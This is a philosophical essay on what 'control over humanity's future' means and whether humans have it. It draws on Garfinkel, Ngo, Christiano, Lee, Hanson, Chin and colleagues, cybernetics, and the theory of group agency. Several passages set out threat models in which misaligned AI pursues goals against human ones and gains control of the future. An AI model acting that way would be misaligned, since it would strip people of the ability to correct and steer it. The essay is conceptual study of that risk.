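# What control over humanity's future means and whether humans have it now

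## The fear of losing control and the reply that nobody ever had it

Writers on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often warn that humanity could lose control of its future. A common reply is that humanity has no such control to lose, because markets, cultural change and rivalry between states have always shaped history in ways that nobody chose. The dispute is partly about history and partly about what "control" means. It may mean something like a driver's control of a car, or it may mean the say that a whole species has in what becomes of its descendants. Evidence that humanity lacks one kind of control need not show that it lacks the other.

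Richard Ngo summarized the warning as the "second species" argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do almost all the work humans do.) Ngo wrote that humans control the world more than any other species does because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. In his argument, AI systems will eventually be better than humans at the tasks that keep humans in that position. If those systems pursue goals that conflict with human goals, humanity could become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth and lose the ability to create a worthwhile future. The argument's final premise is that developing such AIs would lead to them "gaining control of humanity's future".

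Arguments of this kind often use the terms "misaligned AI" and "existential catastrophe." A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers or users did not want; in Ngo's version, it aims at outcomes that are undesirable by human standards, at the expense of human goals. An existential catastrophe permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Joe Carlsmith, in *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, speaks of an event that could destroy the entire future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's more exact definition, which Guive Assadi quotes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, covers both the annihilation of intelligent life from Earth and any permanent and drastic reduction in what that life could have become. People could survive such a reduction in large numbers, so a permanent loss of control might count as an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody.

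David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argued in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in August 2025 that humans could lose control over the future even if every AI did exactly what its operators told it to do.

### The objection, premise by premise

Ben Garfinkel, in *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a website where people discuss how to do the most good), noticed that the warnings had changed. Discussions of AI risk sometimes concern a fairly specific disaster in which AI quickly wipes humanity out. Increasingly, Garfinkel observed, the emphasis falls on the more abstract idea of humanity losing control of its future, and he doubted that this idea was clear. The post is informal and has no numbered steps. In order, and with a last step that Garfinkel himself does not take, the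 reasoning goes like this:

1. Nobody chose the largest changes in human history, such as agriculture, the state and industrialisation.
2. The forces behind those changes, mainly competition and random drift, still operate.
3. As long as they operate, no generation chooses the future.
4. Nobody can lose what they do not have.

It follows that humanity cannot lose control of its future, because it has never had it. That conclusion is the no-control objection.

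The historical claim is the most solid part of the argument. Garfinkel looks back ten thousand years and points out that no one decided that settled farming would replace hunting and gathering, that states would grow more complex, that slavery would become common, that disease would spread, or that social hierarchies and divisions between the sexes would become stricter. He thinks much the same is true of the transition to the modern world, and adds that perhaps nobody even understood it while it was happening. This addition strengthens the claim, because even if people in 1750 had voted on industrialisation, they could not have known what it would bring.

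Assadi, whose research Garfinkel supervised, likewise attributes the spread of farming to competition for land. The writer Jared Diamond once called the adoption of agriculture the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, since no one chose this path for humanity. Each band that planted a field chose to do so, presumably for reasons that made sense at the time. But nobody chose the combined result of those decisions, and the objection depends only on that point.

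Garfinkel grants in a footnote that notable individuals or groups sometimes have a fairly lasting and important influence, and gives the early Christians as an example. This concession is larger than its place in a footnote suggests, because it separates making a difference from getting the outcome one intended, which the word "control" tends to run together. The early Christians plainly made a difference to what came after them, but the Europe of 1500 may not have been what they were aiming at. Influence of this kind, whether or not the results were intended, has been common throughout history, and the objection that nobody ever had control is compatible with a great deal of it.

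Competition spreads whatever helps a group to outproduce or outfight its neighbours, whether or not the group's members like the result. Drift is change that builds up without any such pressure, as when two regions come to differ in their customs for no particular reason. Garfinkel puts much more weight on technological and economic change, and the pressures that come with it, than on drift. A commenter under the post raised vegetarianism, which for centuries has been far more common in India than in China, even southern China, where the climate and crops are more like India's. Garfinkel agreed that such differences can matter and can last, but thought that technology and economics had mattered more over long enough periods. He guessed, on intuition, that without technological or economic change the average society of AD 1000 would have differed less than half as much from that of 10,000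 BC. It is hard to see how anyone could measure this.

He also doubts that changes in values drove the rise of farming. In his view, people became less egalitarian and more favourable to slavery in significant part because their economy had changed. If he is right, whether people get what they want may be a poor measure of control. A generation could be content with its world because that world had shaped its wants.

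The post gives less support for the claim that these forces *still* operate. Garfinkel mentions *The Age of Em*, a book by the economist Robin Hanson about a future economy of emulated human brains running on computers. He calls it the most serious effort to describe a possible future in detail and notes that it contains many features that most people today would not endorse. But even a careful forecast is weak evidence about which forces operate now. Assadi is more guarded. He concedes that modern societies keep many practices that seem to put them at a competitive disadvantage, which suggests that the pressure has eased, but he gives reasons to think the easing may be temporary. He argues, for example, that income per head cannot grow for ever on fixed resources, and that population growth could later push people back towards subsistence, with little left to spend on anything but survival.

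The conclusion that "no generation chooses the future" depends on competition continuing, a condition that people who repeat the objection tend to forget. Garfinkel's sentence begins with "as long as". Assadi lists three developments that might end competition or weaken it enough to leave room for choice: a world government, strong coordination among several powers, or technology that favours defence so heavily that each community can ignore its rivals. For most of history, the technology needed to run a world government did not exist. Assadi concludes that humanity's past lack of choice is limited evidence about whether it will choose its future. The historical record is much better evidence that humanity has not had control than that it could never have it.

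The clearest statement of the principle that nobody can lose what they do not have comes from the engineer Edward A. Lee (2021). He answers the question in his title, *Are We Losing Control?*, with "no", because "we never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have". The principle is hard to dispute, but it settles the matter only if control is something one either has or lacks, and Lee's next sentences make that doubtful. He writes that people should not give up, because they can still nudge the process, and gentle nudging can redirect even a supertanker. The ability to redirect the process in this way is worth having, and people could lose it even if they never had full control.

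Garfinkel draws a milder conclusion than Lee. He calls the phrase "losing control of our future" ambiguous, describes his own point as somewhat pedantic, and suggests three clearer worries instead. He still thinks the outcome of the AI transition could be much worse by present values than the outcome of the farming transition was by the values of hunter-gatherers. He separates the question of whether the outcome will be worse from the question of whether people will have less freedom to choose it. The no-control objection bears on the second question, so someone could accept it entirely and still fear AI as much as before.

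### Other versions of the objection

Lee's essay is more about technology than history. After forty years of writing software, he came to reject what he calls "digital creationism", the idea that technology results from deliberate, top-down design. He argues that engineers are closer to agents of mutation in a Darwinian process. In his view, the tools, programming languages and existing programs around them shape what they build more than their own decisions do, and the surrounding culture then affects what survives at least as much as they do. He borrows an image from the French philosopher Alain, who wrote that every fishing boat in Brittany is copied from another and that bad boats sink before anyone copies them, so the sea fashions the boats. Lee suggests that, in the same way, teenagers may have done more than software engineers to fashion Facebook.

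Lee thinks privacy laws have achieved little, perhaps because they assume that changing the behaviour of companies and engineers is enough, when users give up their privacy even after explicit warnings. The example shows that it is difficult to steer a technology by acting on its producers alone, but not that steering is impossible. Lee himself recommends public education and changes to the law on libel and hate speech. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) cites Lee's essay as its source for the view that humans never had control and so cannot lose it.

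Hanson takes a similar position further. In *No One Rules The World*, he argues that no one has control because coordination is hard. Most people only dimly understand the consequences of their actions, and even when they do understand, they struggle to act together, so many local actions can add up to a result most of them dislike. He thinks this is especially true of technology, which has mostly appeared whenever someone somewhere wanted it enough, whatever the rest of the world thought. "Mostly, no one has been driving the tech train," he writes. In 2023, when large language models such as ChatGPT had alarmed many people, he argued in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* that even without AI the default future "was never going to be aligned" with what people now want.

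If nobody has ever controlled humanity's future, there is little reason to single AI out. A commenter under Garfinkel's post pointed to an essay in which Hanson argues, roughly, that human culture is already plastic enough to produce a very wide range of values, so people who worry about value drift (change in values over generations that does not come from reasoning those people would endorse) need not focus on machines. Garfinkel did not accept this support. He replied that human biology creates at least very strong biases towards certain values, and that an AI system need not share them. So even people who doubt that humanity has ever chosen its future do not all agree that AI would leave things much as they were. Garfinkel's argument seems stronger. Humans kept caring about food, status and their children through ten thousand years of unchosen change, so that history is weak evidence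 about change among agents who might care about none of these.

### Where the objection is open to attack

The objection would matter less if the arguments about AI didn't depend on the control it denies, and Ngo's version may not. He starts from the claim that humans control the world *more than any other species does*, which can be true even if no human ever chose the direction of history. He notes that the computer scientist Stuart Russell has called the same worry the "gorilla problem". The name fits because gorillas can't protect themselves against humans, even though nobody thinks they ever had a plan for the long-run future. Arguments about extinction depend even less on control, because the death of everyone would be a disaster whoever had been in charge.

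In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) makes the stronger claim that humans who think and talk about the future they want are at present "a powerful force that is able to steer our trajectory". He expects this force to weaken as forms of reasoning developed through trial and error overtake human reasoning, until human intentions no longer determine where society goes. If the no-control objection is sound, he is wrong about the present, or at least overstates human influence, and humans have less control to lose than he thinks.

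It is also unclear who "humanity" is. Lee asks what "we" could mean in the question of whether we are losing control. He finds the idea of 7.8 billion people collectively controlling anything absurd, and wonders whether "we" means the engineers of Silicon Valley, the investors of Wall Street or the politicians. He doesn't settle this, but still answers the question for "we". In the comments under Garfinkel's post, one reader noticed a different ambiguity: they had taken "humanity" to mean the people alive today, while Garfinkel meant the people of any given period. If the word means people alive today, they lose control whenever their descendants build a world they would have rejected, and by that standard every generation of hunter-gatherers whose descendants took up farming lost it too. If it means the people of each period, control depends on whether they have a say in what comes next,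 and later generations could have less say, or more, whether or not their ancestors would approve of how they use it.

Whether people ever had control, though, depends mostly on what "control" means. Garfinkel's reasoning treats it as the ability to choose the long-run shape of the world, and hardly anyone would claim that a past generation had that. *The Choice Transition*, an essay on which forces shape history and how that might change, gives the example of people in the 1870s, whose hopes for their great-great-grandchildren do not seem especially close to a world of nuclear weapons, social media and climate change. Yet the same essay treats the obstacles to steering as matters of degree. People have some ability to foresee long-run results, some concern about them and some capacity to coordinate, and they have put astronauts on the moon and eradicated smallpox. If this partial ability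 counts as control, people have had it in many cases where Garfinkel finds none.

Chin and colleagues complain that even long discussions of loss of control do not first establish what control is. They tie control to setting goals and reliably achieving them, and treat it as relative to a particular holder and a particular level of goal. On those terms, the claim that humanity never had control is incomplete until someone specifies who was supposed to have had it, and over what.

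## What being in control of something requires

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. They shorten this to the ability to "set and get goals". Their definition doesn't mention power over other things because, they say, such power may fail to bring people what they want. For example, a farmer who has a good harvest but can't cook still goes hungry.

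Each part of the definition rules something out. Nobody can control whether they travel faster than light, because doing so would break the laws of physics. An honest lottery player can win but can't do so reliably, so they don't control whether they win. The sun will rise tomorrow whatever anyone does, so humanity doesn't control the sunrise, even though it gets the outcome it wants. Which goals are attainable also changes over time. For most of history, nobody could plausibly have set out to put a person on the moon, but by the middle of the twentieth century the United States could.

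Chin and colleagues call whoever sets a goal an "entity", and whatever it uses to achieve that goal a "system". An entity may be one person, an organised group, a loose group such as the world's mathematicians, or humanity as a whole. An entity and its system can overlap. When the US government set out to put a man on the moon, its system was the Apollo programme, which included parts of the government itself as well as private companies and, at its height, up to 400,000 workers.

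### Four requirements

Someone in control must be able to keep setting goals, and to change them when they fail or stop being worth pursuing. A job seeker who gets no interviews can apply elsewhere or eventually retire early. Chin and colleagues arrange goals in levels, with ideals at the top and strategic, tactical and operational goals below them. Control at one level doesn't guarantee control at another. If bad weather closes a road, a delivery company may fail to get one truck through but still deliver the goods on time by another route. On this account, a thermostat that keeps an office near 20°C isn't in control of anything, because a person chose the temperature.

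To achieve a goal, the system must repeatedly sense the current situation, choose an action, carry it out, and sense what has changed. Whoever or whatever decides needs a model of the surroundings good enough to predict roughly what each action would lead to, a point that Chin and colleagues take from a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby. The actions can be indirect. A delivery company, for example, sets routes and schedules and offers bonuses, while its drivers steer the trucks.

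The system also needs enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in its way, a requirement called requisite variety. A heater that copes with a mild winter may fail in a blizzard, and even a powerful heater is useless if its thermostat reads the temperature once a year. Only capacity that the system will actually use counts. A powerful heater set never to run at full power is no better in a blizzard than a weak one. Likewise, emergency powers add nothing to a government's control if no minister would ever dare to use them.

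In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby stated exactly how the number of responses available to a regulator, meaning whatever is supposed to keep things on course, limits its control. Suppose a regulator faces eight kinds of disturbance and has only two responses, and that giving the same response to two different disturbances always produces two different outcomes. Each response can then produce a particular outcome for at most one disturbance, so at most two of the eight disturbances can end in the same outcome. The eight disturbances must therefore lead to at least four different outcomes, however well the regulator chooses. It would need at least eight responses to bring them all to a single outcome.

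The same sum is simpler in bits, where each bit stands for one doubling of the number of possibilities. Eight disturbances make 3 bits and two responses make 1 bit. Subtracting 1 from 3 leaves 2 bits, or four outcomes. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the general form:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Here V(E) is the variety of outcomes, V(D) the variety of disturbances and V(R) the variety of responses, all in bits. K is buffering, which is anything that absorbs disturbances without a response, such as thick walls that keep out the cold. In the example above, one bit of buffering would reduce the minimum number of outcomes from four to two.

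People often quote a stronger version of the law, in which a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Principia Cybernetica Web rejects this version because it leaves out buffering, and gives a bacterium as a counterexample. The bacterium has just two actions, moving randomly more or less, yet it finds food and avoids poison in quite complicated surroundings. Dewhurst (1991) goes further in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calling the law a "limited tautology" and warning that engineers who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook good designs.

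The arithmetic follows from its assumptions, so this criticism doesn't refute it, but the assumptions may not hold in a given case. One response sometimes deals with many disturbances. A government that pays for temporary housing, for example, may get much the same result after a flood, a fire or an earthquake. Nobody has counted the kinds of disturbance that a civilization faces, so the law can't show how much control humanity has. But it does give a reason to doubt that a body with very few ways of acting could hold a changeable world to a narrow set of outcomes, whether or not those outcomes are good.

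The last requirement concerns systems made up of people or groups with goals of their own. Those goals must fit the higher goal well enough, but only where the two meet. A driver who dislikes the delivery company's plans doesn't threaten its control as long as the parcels arrive. This requirement can conflict with the need for variety. Strict rules keep drivers in line with the company, but leave them fewer ways to cope when something unexpected happens. Chin and colleagues connect this with the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's "control paradox", in which more control in one place tends to go with less in another. A manager who dictates every step to a team of researchers may be less likely to get a solution than one who leaves them alone.

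### Voters, dictators and passengers

A voter influences an election but controls only their own vote. Even if their candidate wins by a single vote, so that their vote made the difference, they did not control the result, because it depended just as much on the votes of thousands of strangers.

Power comes closer to control, but a person can have a lot of power and little control. Imagine a dictator who orders every farm in the country to plant only wheat. The farmers obey, but much of the soil turns out to be wrong for wheat, and people go hungry. The dictator controlled what the farmers planted but not what people had to eat, because he couldn't foresee what his order would do. Being able to predict something isn't enough either. An astronomer can predict an eclipse decades ahead but can't do anything to stop it. If she were tracking an asteroid on course for the Earth, her prediction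 would become part of a control loop only if someone had the means to deflect it.

A veto is a less obvious form of control. Train drivers on strike can't make the company raise their pay, but they can stop the trains. "No trains run today" is a goal they can achieve reliably, and it wouldn't happen without the strike, so by the definition above they are in control of it. Chin and colleagues allow a goal to be a set of desired states of the world, which can be as wide as "anything except this". People could therefore have control through a veto, ruling out some futures without having any say in which of the others they get.

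A passenger on a well-flown plane wants to land in Lisbon and does, but nothing she does in her seat helps bring this about. If the pilot had been bad, she could not have put things right. From where she sits, her safe arrival is good luck, though very dependable luck. She did choose Lisbon when she bought the ticket, and at that moment the airline was her system for getting there. Someone carried aboard asleep would not have made even that choice. People whose lives go well under institutions they neither chose nor can change are in a similar position to his.

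### Steering, and being able to steer elsewhere

In the philosophy of free will, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998) distinguishes guidance control from regulative control. Fischer's *Precis of My Way* (2010) explains the difference with two cars. The first car works normally, and its driver turns right but could have turned left. The second driver turns right in exactly the same way, but his steering has a hidden fault that would make the car veer right if he tried to go in any other direction. He never tries, so the fault makes no difference to what happens.

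Both drivers have guidance control, because each guides the car. Only the first has regulative control, which includes the power to guide the car somewhere else. Fischer compares the second driver to a man in John Locke's example who decides, for his own reasons, to stay in a room that he doesn't know is locked. The man stays voluntarily, though he couldn't have left.

Fischer argues that guidance control is enough for moral responsibility, but that doesn't show it is enough for control of the future. The second car was going to turn right whatever its driver tried, so the right turn looks like a foregone conclusion, and on Chin and colleagues' definition he would then not have been in control of it. If competition would have pushed every society into industry whatever its people wanted, then the people of a society who happened to want industry and worked hard for it would be in the second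 driver's position. The no-control objection is best read as a denial of regulative control, since plenty of people in the past did guide their societies.

Guidance control still requires more than getting one's way. The process by which a person decides must respond to reasons and be the person's own, so someone acting under hypnosis or after brainwashing lacks guidance control. Chin and colleagues' definition includes no such requirement, although they later treat the radicalising of social media users by recommendation algorithms as a case of lost control. The omission matters for questions about history. If circumstances can shape what a generation wants, as they may have when hunter-gatherers became farmers, people could set and achieve goals while having little say over what those goals were.

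*A new control problem?* (Nyholm, 2022), which is mainly about whether control over robots is always good, describes several ways in which control can vary. It can be direct or indirect. A driver controls a car directly, while someone whose chauffeur follows instructions controls it indirectly. People can't will away a bad mood, but someone who knows that jazz or a run in the forest usually helps has some indirect control over it. Control can also be robust or fragile. A skilled driver stays in control in bad weather and when tired, while a beginner may manage only on a dry road after a good night's sleep.

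Nyholm lists five further dimensions of control: how well a thing tracks one's values or instructions, how well one understands it, whether one can monitor it, how precisely and how often one can intervene, and whether one can change it or stop it. Someone who had all of these in full, across a wide range of circumstances, would have as much control as anyone could. More often, people have them only in part, and different people have different ones. At a large bank, the traders may understand a product that only the regulator monitors and only the board can withdraw. It isn't obvious that any of them controls the product, or that all of them together do.

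### Is the definition too loose or too strict?

If control comes in degrees, a critic can say that everyone has a little of it, so the claim that humanity has some control is true but almost uninformative. Chin and colleagues are open to this objection because they set no general standard for "plausible" or "reliable", and leave both to the context and whoever sets the goal. A factory may count a machine as reliable if it works 95% of the time, while airline passengers would want a much higher rate. Anyone who wants to show that humanity is in control, or that it isn't, can make that conclusion easier to reach by choosing the standard.

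Goals that nobody has stated pose a worse problem. Chin and colleagues allow an observer to infer a group's goal from its behaviour, though they admit that such judgements are rather subjective. Mathematicians never voted to discover mathematical truths, but it is reasonable to say they are trying to. Applied carelessly to history, this method could count any outcome as a success. For example, an observer could look at the industrial revolution, infer that humanity must have been aiming at industry, and conclude that it achieved its goal. To prevent this, the definition should require some evidence of the goal apart from the result, such as a plan made beforehand or efforts to correct the course when events went another way. Mathematicians meet this requirement because they withdraw proofs that turn out to be wrong, but it is doubtful that humanity in 1750 did.

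For someone to be in control, Chin and colleagues require a goal to be reliably achievable, which is less than certain. This addresses the opposite complaint, that nobody ever meets the definition because no plan is certain to work. They agree that "absolute control" is impossible, because loops fail, no system can deal with every possible disturbance, and anyone who works through other people hands some control to them. They also don't require control of every part, just as a shepherd with a dog can move a flock without controlling each sheep.

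They also distinguish being in control of one goal from being in control in general. Being in control of a particular goal means having a system available that can reliably achieve it. The delivery company is in control of delivering its parcels on time, but not of how each driver handles the truck. Being in control in general means choosing only goals and systems where the system can reliably achieve the goal.

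The general version is much less convincing. Read literally, it implies that an ambitious person who attempts one hopeless thing lacks control, while a prisoner has it if he has learned to want only what his cell allows, such as walking a hundred lengths a day, and reliably achieves it. Chin and colleagues could reply that the prisoner has lost the ability to set goals in most areas of life, which they count as a partial loss of control. That seems right, but it means that any judgement of how much control someone has must take into account the range of goals open to them.

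We should therefore keep the definition of control tied to a particular goal. Whether someone has control is then a yes-or-no question, once we specify who they are, what the goal is and how reliably they must be able to achieve it. Their degree of control depends on how many such goals they can achieve, how much those goals matter and how bad conditions can get before they can no longer achieve them. For example, a state might control its currency in ordinary years and lose control of it in a panic. It would not be sensible to summarize all this by saying that everyone or nobody is in control.

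### The denial that anyone can control a society

Some sociologists would reject the question of what control requires when the thing to be controlled is a society. Steven Watson and Erik Brezovec build on the work of the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann in *Autopoietic programs in an autopoietic ecology* (2025), which Chin and colleagues quote and answer. Watson and Brezovec see political systems and public debate as autopoietic, or self-producing, meaning that they keep themselves going by their own internal workings. In their view, an outsider can only "perturb" such a system, not instruct it, and what happens next depends on the system itself. They compare politics to "turbulent ecologies" and call control a fantasy that is now collapsing. They recommend what they call attunement, which means intervening in ways that fit a system's own logic.

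Luhmann wrote about the question in an essay in the 2020 collection *Politische Steuerung* ("Political Steering"). According to a Chinese commentary on the essay, *魯曼對於政治調控的看法*, he objected to the picture of a subject who steers an object. In his theory, steering means reducing a difference, and the system must have set that difference for itself. For instance, a government might try to close the gap between unemployment and its own target for unemployment, while firms continue to respond to prices and profits.

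Chin and colleagues reply that attunement is very close to what they mean by control. Watson and Brezovec recommend observing how a system works and shaping its conditions instead of issuing commands, and a delivery company does this when it offers its drivers a bonus. Chin and colleagues think the disagreement is partly about framing, since one side stresses the limits on what outsiders can do and the other stresses the ability that remains. They add that giving up the word "control" means losing a way to distinguish a government that can steer towards its goals from one that can't.

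Some support for this reply comes from within systems theory. Willke, in *Forms of Societal Self-Steering*, agrees that hierarchy can't be the overall principle for guiding a modern society, but leaves room for "contextual intervention", a gentler use of power that works on a system's conditions. The reply is also supported by how political scientists define political steering. According to the sociologist Renate Mayntz in *Steering*, they define it as a deliberate *attempt* to direct society or parts of it. Nobody in this debate denies that governments make such attempts all the time. The disagreement is about how often the attempts work.

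That disagreement is about more than framing, though, and Chin and colleagues are too quick here. Suppose a health ministry raises the tobacco tax to cut smoking by a tenth. If smoking falls by about that much, and the ministry can adjust the tax when it doesn't, then the ministry is in control of that goal, even though it never gave a smoker an order. If smokers turn to smuggled cigarettes one year and something worse the next, in ways nobody could have foreseen, then Watson and Brezovec are right about tobacco and the ministry has only influence. We can't tell from a general theory of self-producing systems which of these will happen.

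## Who could be in control: persons, institutions or humanity as a whole

Individual control is a person's control over his or her own life and surroundings. Institutional control is the control that an organised body, such as a firm or a state, has over what it can affect. A ministry that taxes tobacco may control the national smoking rate, for example, while each smoker decides whether to light the next cigarette. Civilizational control would be control by humanity as a whole over the long-run direction of the world.

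Persons, institutions or humanity as a whole can gain control while one of the others loses it. When East Germany opened its borders in November 1989, its citizens gained a real choice about where to live, and the state lost control over who left. Conscription has the opposite effect, because an army that can call up every young man is better able to hold a frontier, but the young men are less able to plan their lives.

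Someone who can buy antibiotics without a prescription has more control over her own infections. But if billions of people buy them this way, resistant bacteria spread faster and humanity becomes less able to keep infections curable. A compulsory vaccination campaign that wipes out a disease gives humanity control over whether anyone catches it, but takes away people's choice to refuse the vaccine.

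Institutions can also gain control at humanity's expense. Two rival states with nuclear arsenals may each have more control over whether anyone invades them, while humanity is less able to prevent nuclear war. The reverse happened with the ban on CFCs, the gases that were damaging the ozone layer. Chin and colleagues cite it as a case in which humanity noticed a problem, decided what to do and did it. The chemical companies that made the gases lost some control over what they could sell.

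The total amount of control is not fixed, either. Chin and colleagues worry that governments could use AI to strengthen their control at their citizens' expense, but they also point out that many parties can lose control at once. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. A failure at one of them could leave thousands of firms unable to do their work, without anyone else gaining the control those firms lost.

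### Humanity as the largest "entity"

Chin and colleagues treat individuals, coordinated groups and humanity as three scales of control. An individual senses, decides and acts within one mind. A coordinated group consists of individuals or smaller groups and can be anything from a small firm to the international system. They say humanity differs in kind from such groups because it has "no defined locus of authority, no explicit objectives" and no designed control loop. Its aims emerge from interactions among billions of people and many institutions.

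Surprisingly, then, they also say humanity has largely been "in the driver's seat" throughout history, setting its goals and achieving them. One of their examples is the rise of Christianity in third-century Rome. They write that during the Plague of Cyprian, pagans left the sick for dead while Christians nursed them, so more people survived and the faith began to flourish. Even if this happened, Christianity seems to have spread because it helped its believers rather than because Rome, let alone humanity, decided that it should. Someone who thinks that nobody has ever controlled history could therefore use the same example.

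They also mention the Kyoto Protocol and the United Nations' Millennium Development Goals. These are better examples, since they contain explicit goals. But it was states that agreed to them, and Chin and colleagues count the international system as a coordinated group. They say the United Nations can be said to have acted on humanity's behalf, which is different from humanity acting. Similarly, when a guardian signs a contract on behalf of a baby, the baby hasn't decided anything.

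### Some humans, each human, or all of them together

The sentence "humans control the future" could be about some people, each person, or all humans taken together. "Humans have walked on the moon" is true because twelve people did. "Humans need sleep" is true of each person. "Humans outnumber elephants" is true only of all humans taken together.

The sentence "Humans control the future" can be read in three ways. If it means that some humans do, it could be true because of a handful of presidents, executives and scientists, while everyone else had no say. If it means that each person controls the future a little, it probably confuses control with influence. Almost everyone makes some difference to what happens later, but eight billion small influences don't add up to control unless something directs them towards a goal. The sentence is a claim about civilizational control only if it means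 that all humans control the future together. *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'* (Wringe, 2018) draws a similar distinction about duties. A duty of humanity to end poverty, for example, might be a duty that each person has, or one that everyone shares as a group.

People can therefore agree with one of these claims and reject another. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano says that humans who think and talk about the future are a powerful force. That could be true even if humanity doesn't act as a single body and many separate people and organisations each push for something different. A dictator who took over the world would make it truer that *some* humans control the future, but most people would not count that as a gain for humanity.

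### Whose future?

It is similarly unclear whether control of the future would belong to the people alive today or to the people of each period. In the exchange under Garfinkel's post, the reader suggested that AI, even if it killed nobody, could open up possibilities that people today would endorse much less than whatever future humans would otherwise choose. Garfinkel agreed, but thought the same had been true of farming by the standards of hunter-gatherers. Once it was clear which people each of them meant, the reader accepted that future people might have less freedom to choose for reasons unrelated to misaligned AI.

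These two kinds of control can conflict. If one generation fixed the laws, values and way of life of all its descendants, it would have as much control over them as anyone could have, and they would have almost none over their own time. A generation that left its descendants free to choose would have to accept that they might choose something it would hate. So it is not obviously bad that no generation has ever determined what its descendants would be like.

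It would be worse if people had no say even in their own time. Earlier generations can cause this without meaning to. For example, once a farming valley held more people than hunting could feed, those born there could hardly go back to hunting, even if they preferred it.

Each generation could also control what happens in its own time without anyone controlling the long run. If a ship changed captains every few hours and each steered wherever he liked, someone would always be in control of the ship, but nobody would have chosen where it ended up after a month. It isn't clear, though, that a generation can make a decision the way a captain can.

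### What it takes for a group to make up its mind

Christian List and Philip Pettit's book *Group Agency* (2011) is the best-known account of when a group counts as an agent. In their view, an agent must represent how things are, have goals, and be able to act when the world doesn't match those goals. A simple robot that sets fallen cylinders upright would qualify. A company can also qualify if its board learns what is happening from reports and adopts a plan, and its staff carry out that plan.

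In *Abilities and Obligations*, Stephanie Collins adopts the philosopher Carol Rovane's related test of whether a group is committed to "rational unity", meaning a consistent set of beliefs and preferences. The group needn't have achieved this yet. A parliament may vote for a new hospital and then for a budget that can't pay for it, but its members will recognise that one of the votes has to change. Humanity has no such commitment. If some governments tax coal while others subsidise it, nobody has the job of making humanity's policy on coal consistent.

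Albertzart (2025), in *Joint Abilities*, notes that the members of a large trade union may not know enough about one another to act together the way two friends do when they go for a walk. Many philosophers still regard such a union as an agent because of how it organises its members. Humanity lacks this kind of structure, so size alone doesn't explain why it differs from a union.

The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö proposed treating the beliefs and desires of any collection of people, with or without that structure, as a long list of its members' beliefs and desires. Petersson replies in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility* (2007) that we can't work out from this list what the group will decide, and refers to the discursive dilemma. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), Philip Pettit gives an example with three judges, who must order a retrial if either the first trial used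 inadmissible evidence or someone forced the defendant to confess.

| | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | Retrial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Each judge is consistent. If they vote directly on the retrial, they grant it by two votes to one. If they vote on the two reasons and then apply the law, they reject both reasons by two votes to one and there is no retrial. The judges hold the same opinions both times, so we can't determine what the court thinks from those opinions alone.

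The same thing could happen with humanity. Suppose a third of the world's people think a new technology is bad for health, another third think it will destroy jobs, and the rest see nothing wrong. Everyone agrees that the world should ban it if it has either fault. Two thirds of people then want a ban, but two thirds also deny that it is bad for health, and two thirds deny that it will destroy jobs. Asking everyone which way of counting they prefer would not help, because we would need a way of counting those answers too. Petersson takes this point from Pettit, who warns of an infinite regress.

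A group's preferences can cause problems, as its beliefs can. In 1785, the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet showed that majority preferences can form a cycle. For example, if three voters compare settling other planets, raising living standards on Earth, and returning most of the Earth to wild nature, a majority could prefer the first option to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

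| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Planets | Living standards | Nature |
| Ben | Living standards | Nature | Planets |
| Chloe | Nature | Planets | Living standards |

Ana and Chloe prefer planets to living standards. Ana and Ben prefer living standards to nature, and Ben and Chloe prefer nature to planets. Whichever option they adopt, two of the three would prefer the same alternative. If they vote between two options and then between the winner and the third, the third always wins. For example, planets would beat living standards in the first vote and then lose to nature. Someone who knew their preferences and could set the order of the votes would therefore control the result, even though all three voted freely.

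Groups may still be able to want things, despite these examples. If each of the three voters is equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, only 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cycle, or about 6%. With very many voters the figure is about 9%, and it rises when there are more options. Cycles can't occur if the options lie along a line, such as from low taxes to high taxes, and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. When nearly everyone agrees, almost any reasonable procedure gives the same answer. Hardly anyone wants a plague to kill the whole species, so it makes sense to say that humanity wants to avoid such a plague.

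But people disagree about most of what would make a long future good. Where they disagree, the question of what humanity wants may have no answer until there is a procedure for deciding, and the answer may then depend on which procedure is used.

### Can a crowd do what it has no means of deciding to do?

People often say that "we" could end poverty or stop climate change. In 1970 the philosopher Virginia Held asked whether a random collection of individuals could be morally responsible. In one of her cases, as Petersson describes it, several people find an injured person whom none of them can save alone. While they argue about how to help, the victim bleeds to death. Held thought it could be reasonable to blame the group, even though it had no procedure for making decisions, because its failure to adopt one might be what it did wrong.

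Petersson imagines two people who could together have lifted a girder off someone trapped beneath it. If they couldn't communicate, he wouldn't blame either one. If one refused even to think about what they could do together, he would blame that person. But if both agreed to lift and then argued until the victim died over whether to lift on "three" or "ten", he thinks they might be responsible as a group, because they had considered what they could do as a group.

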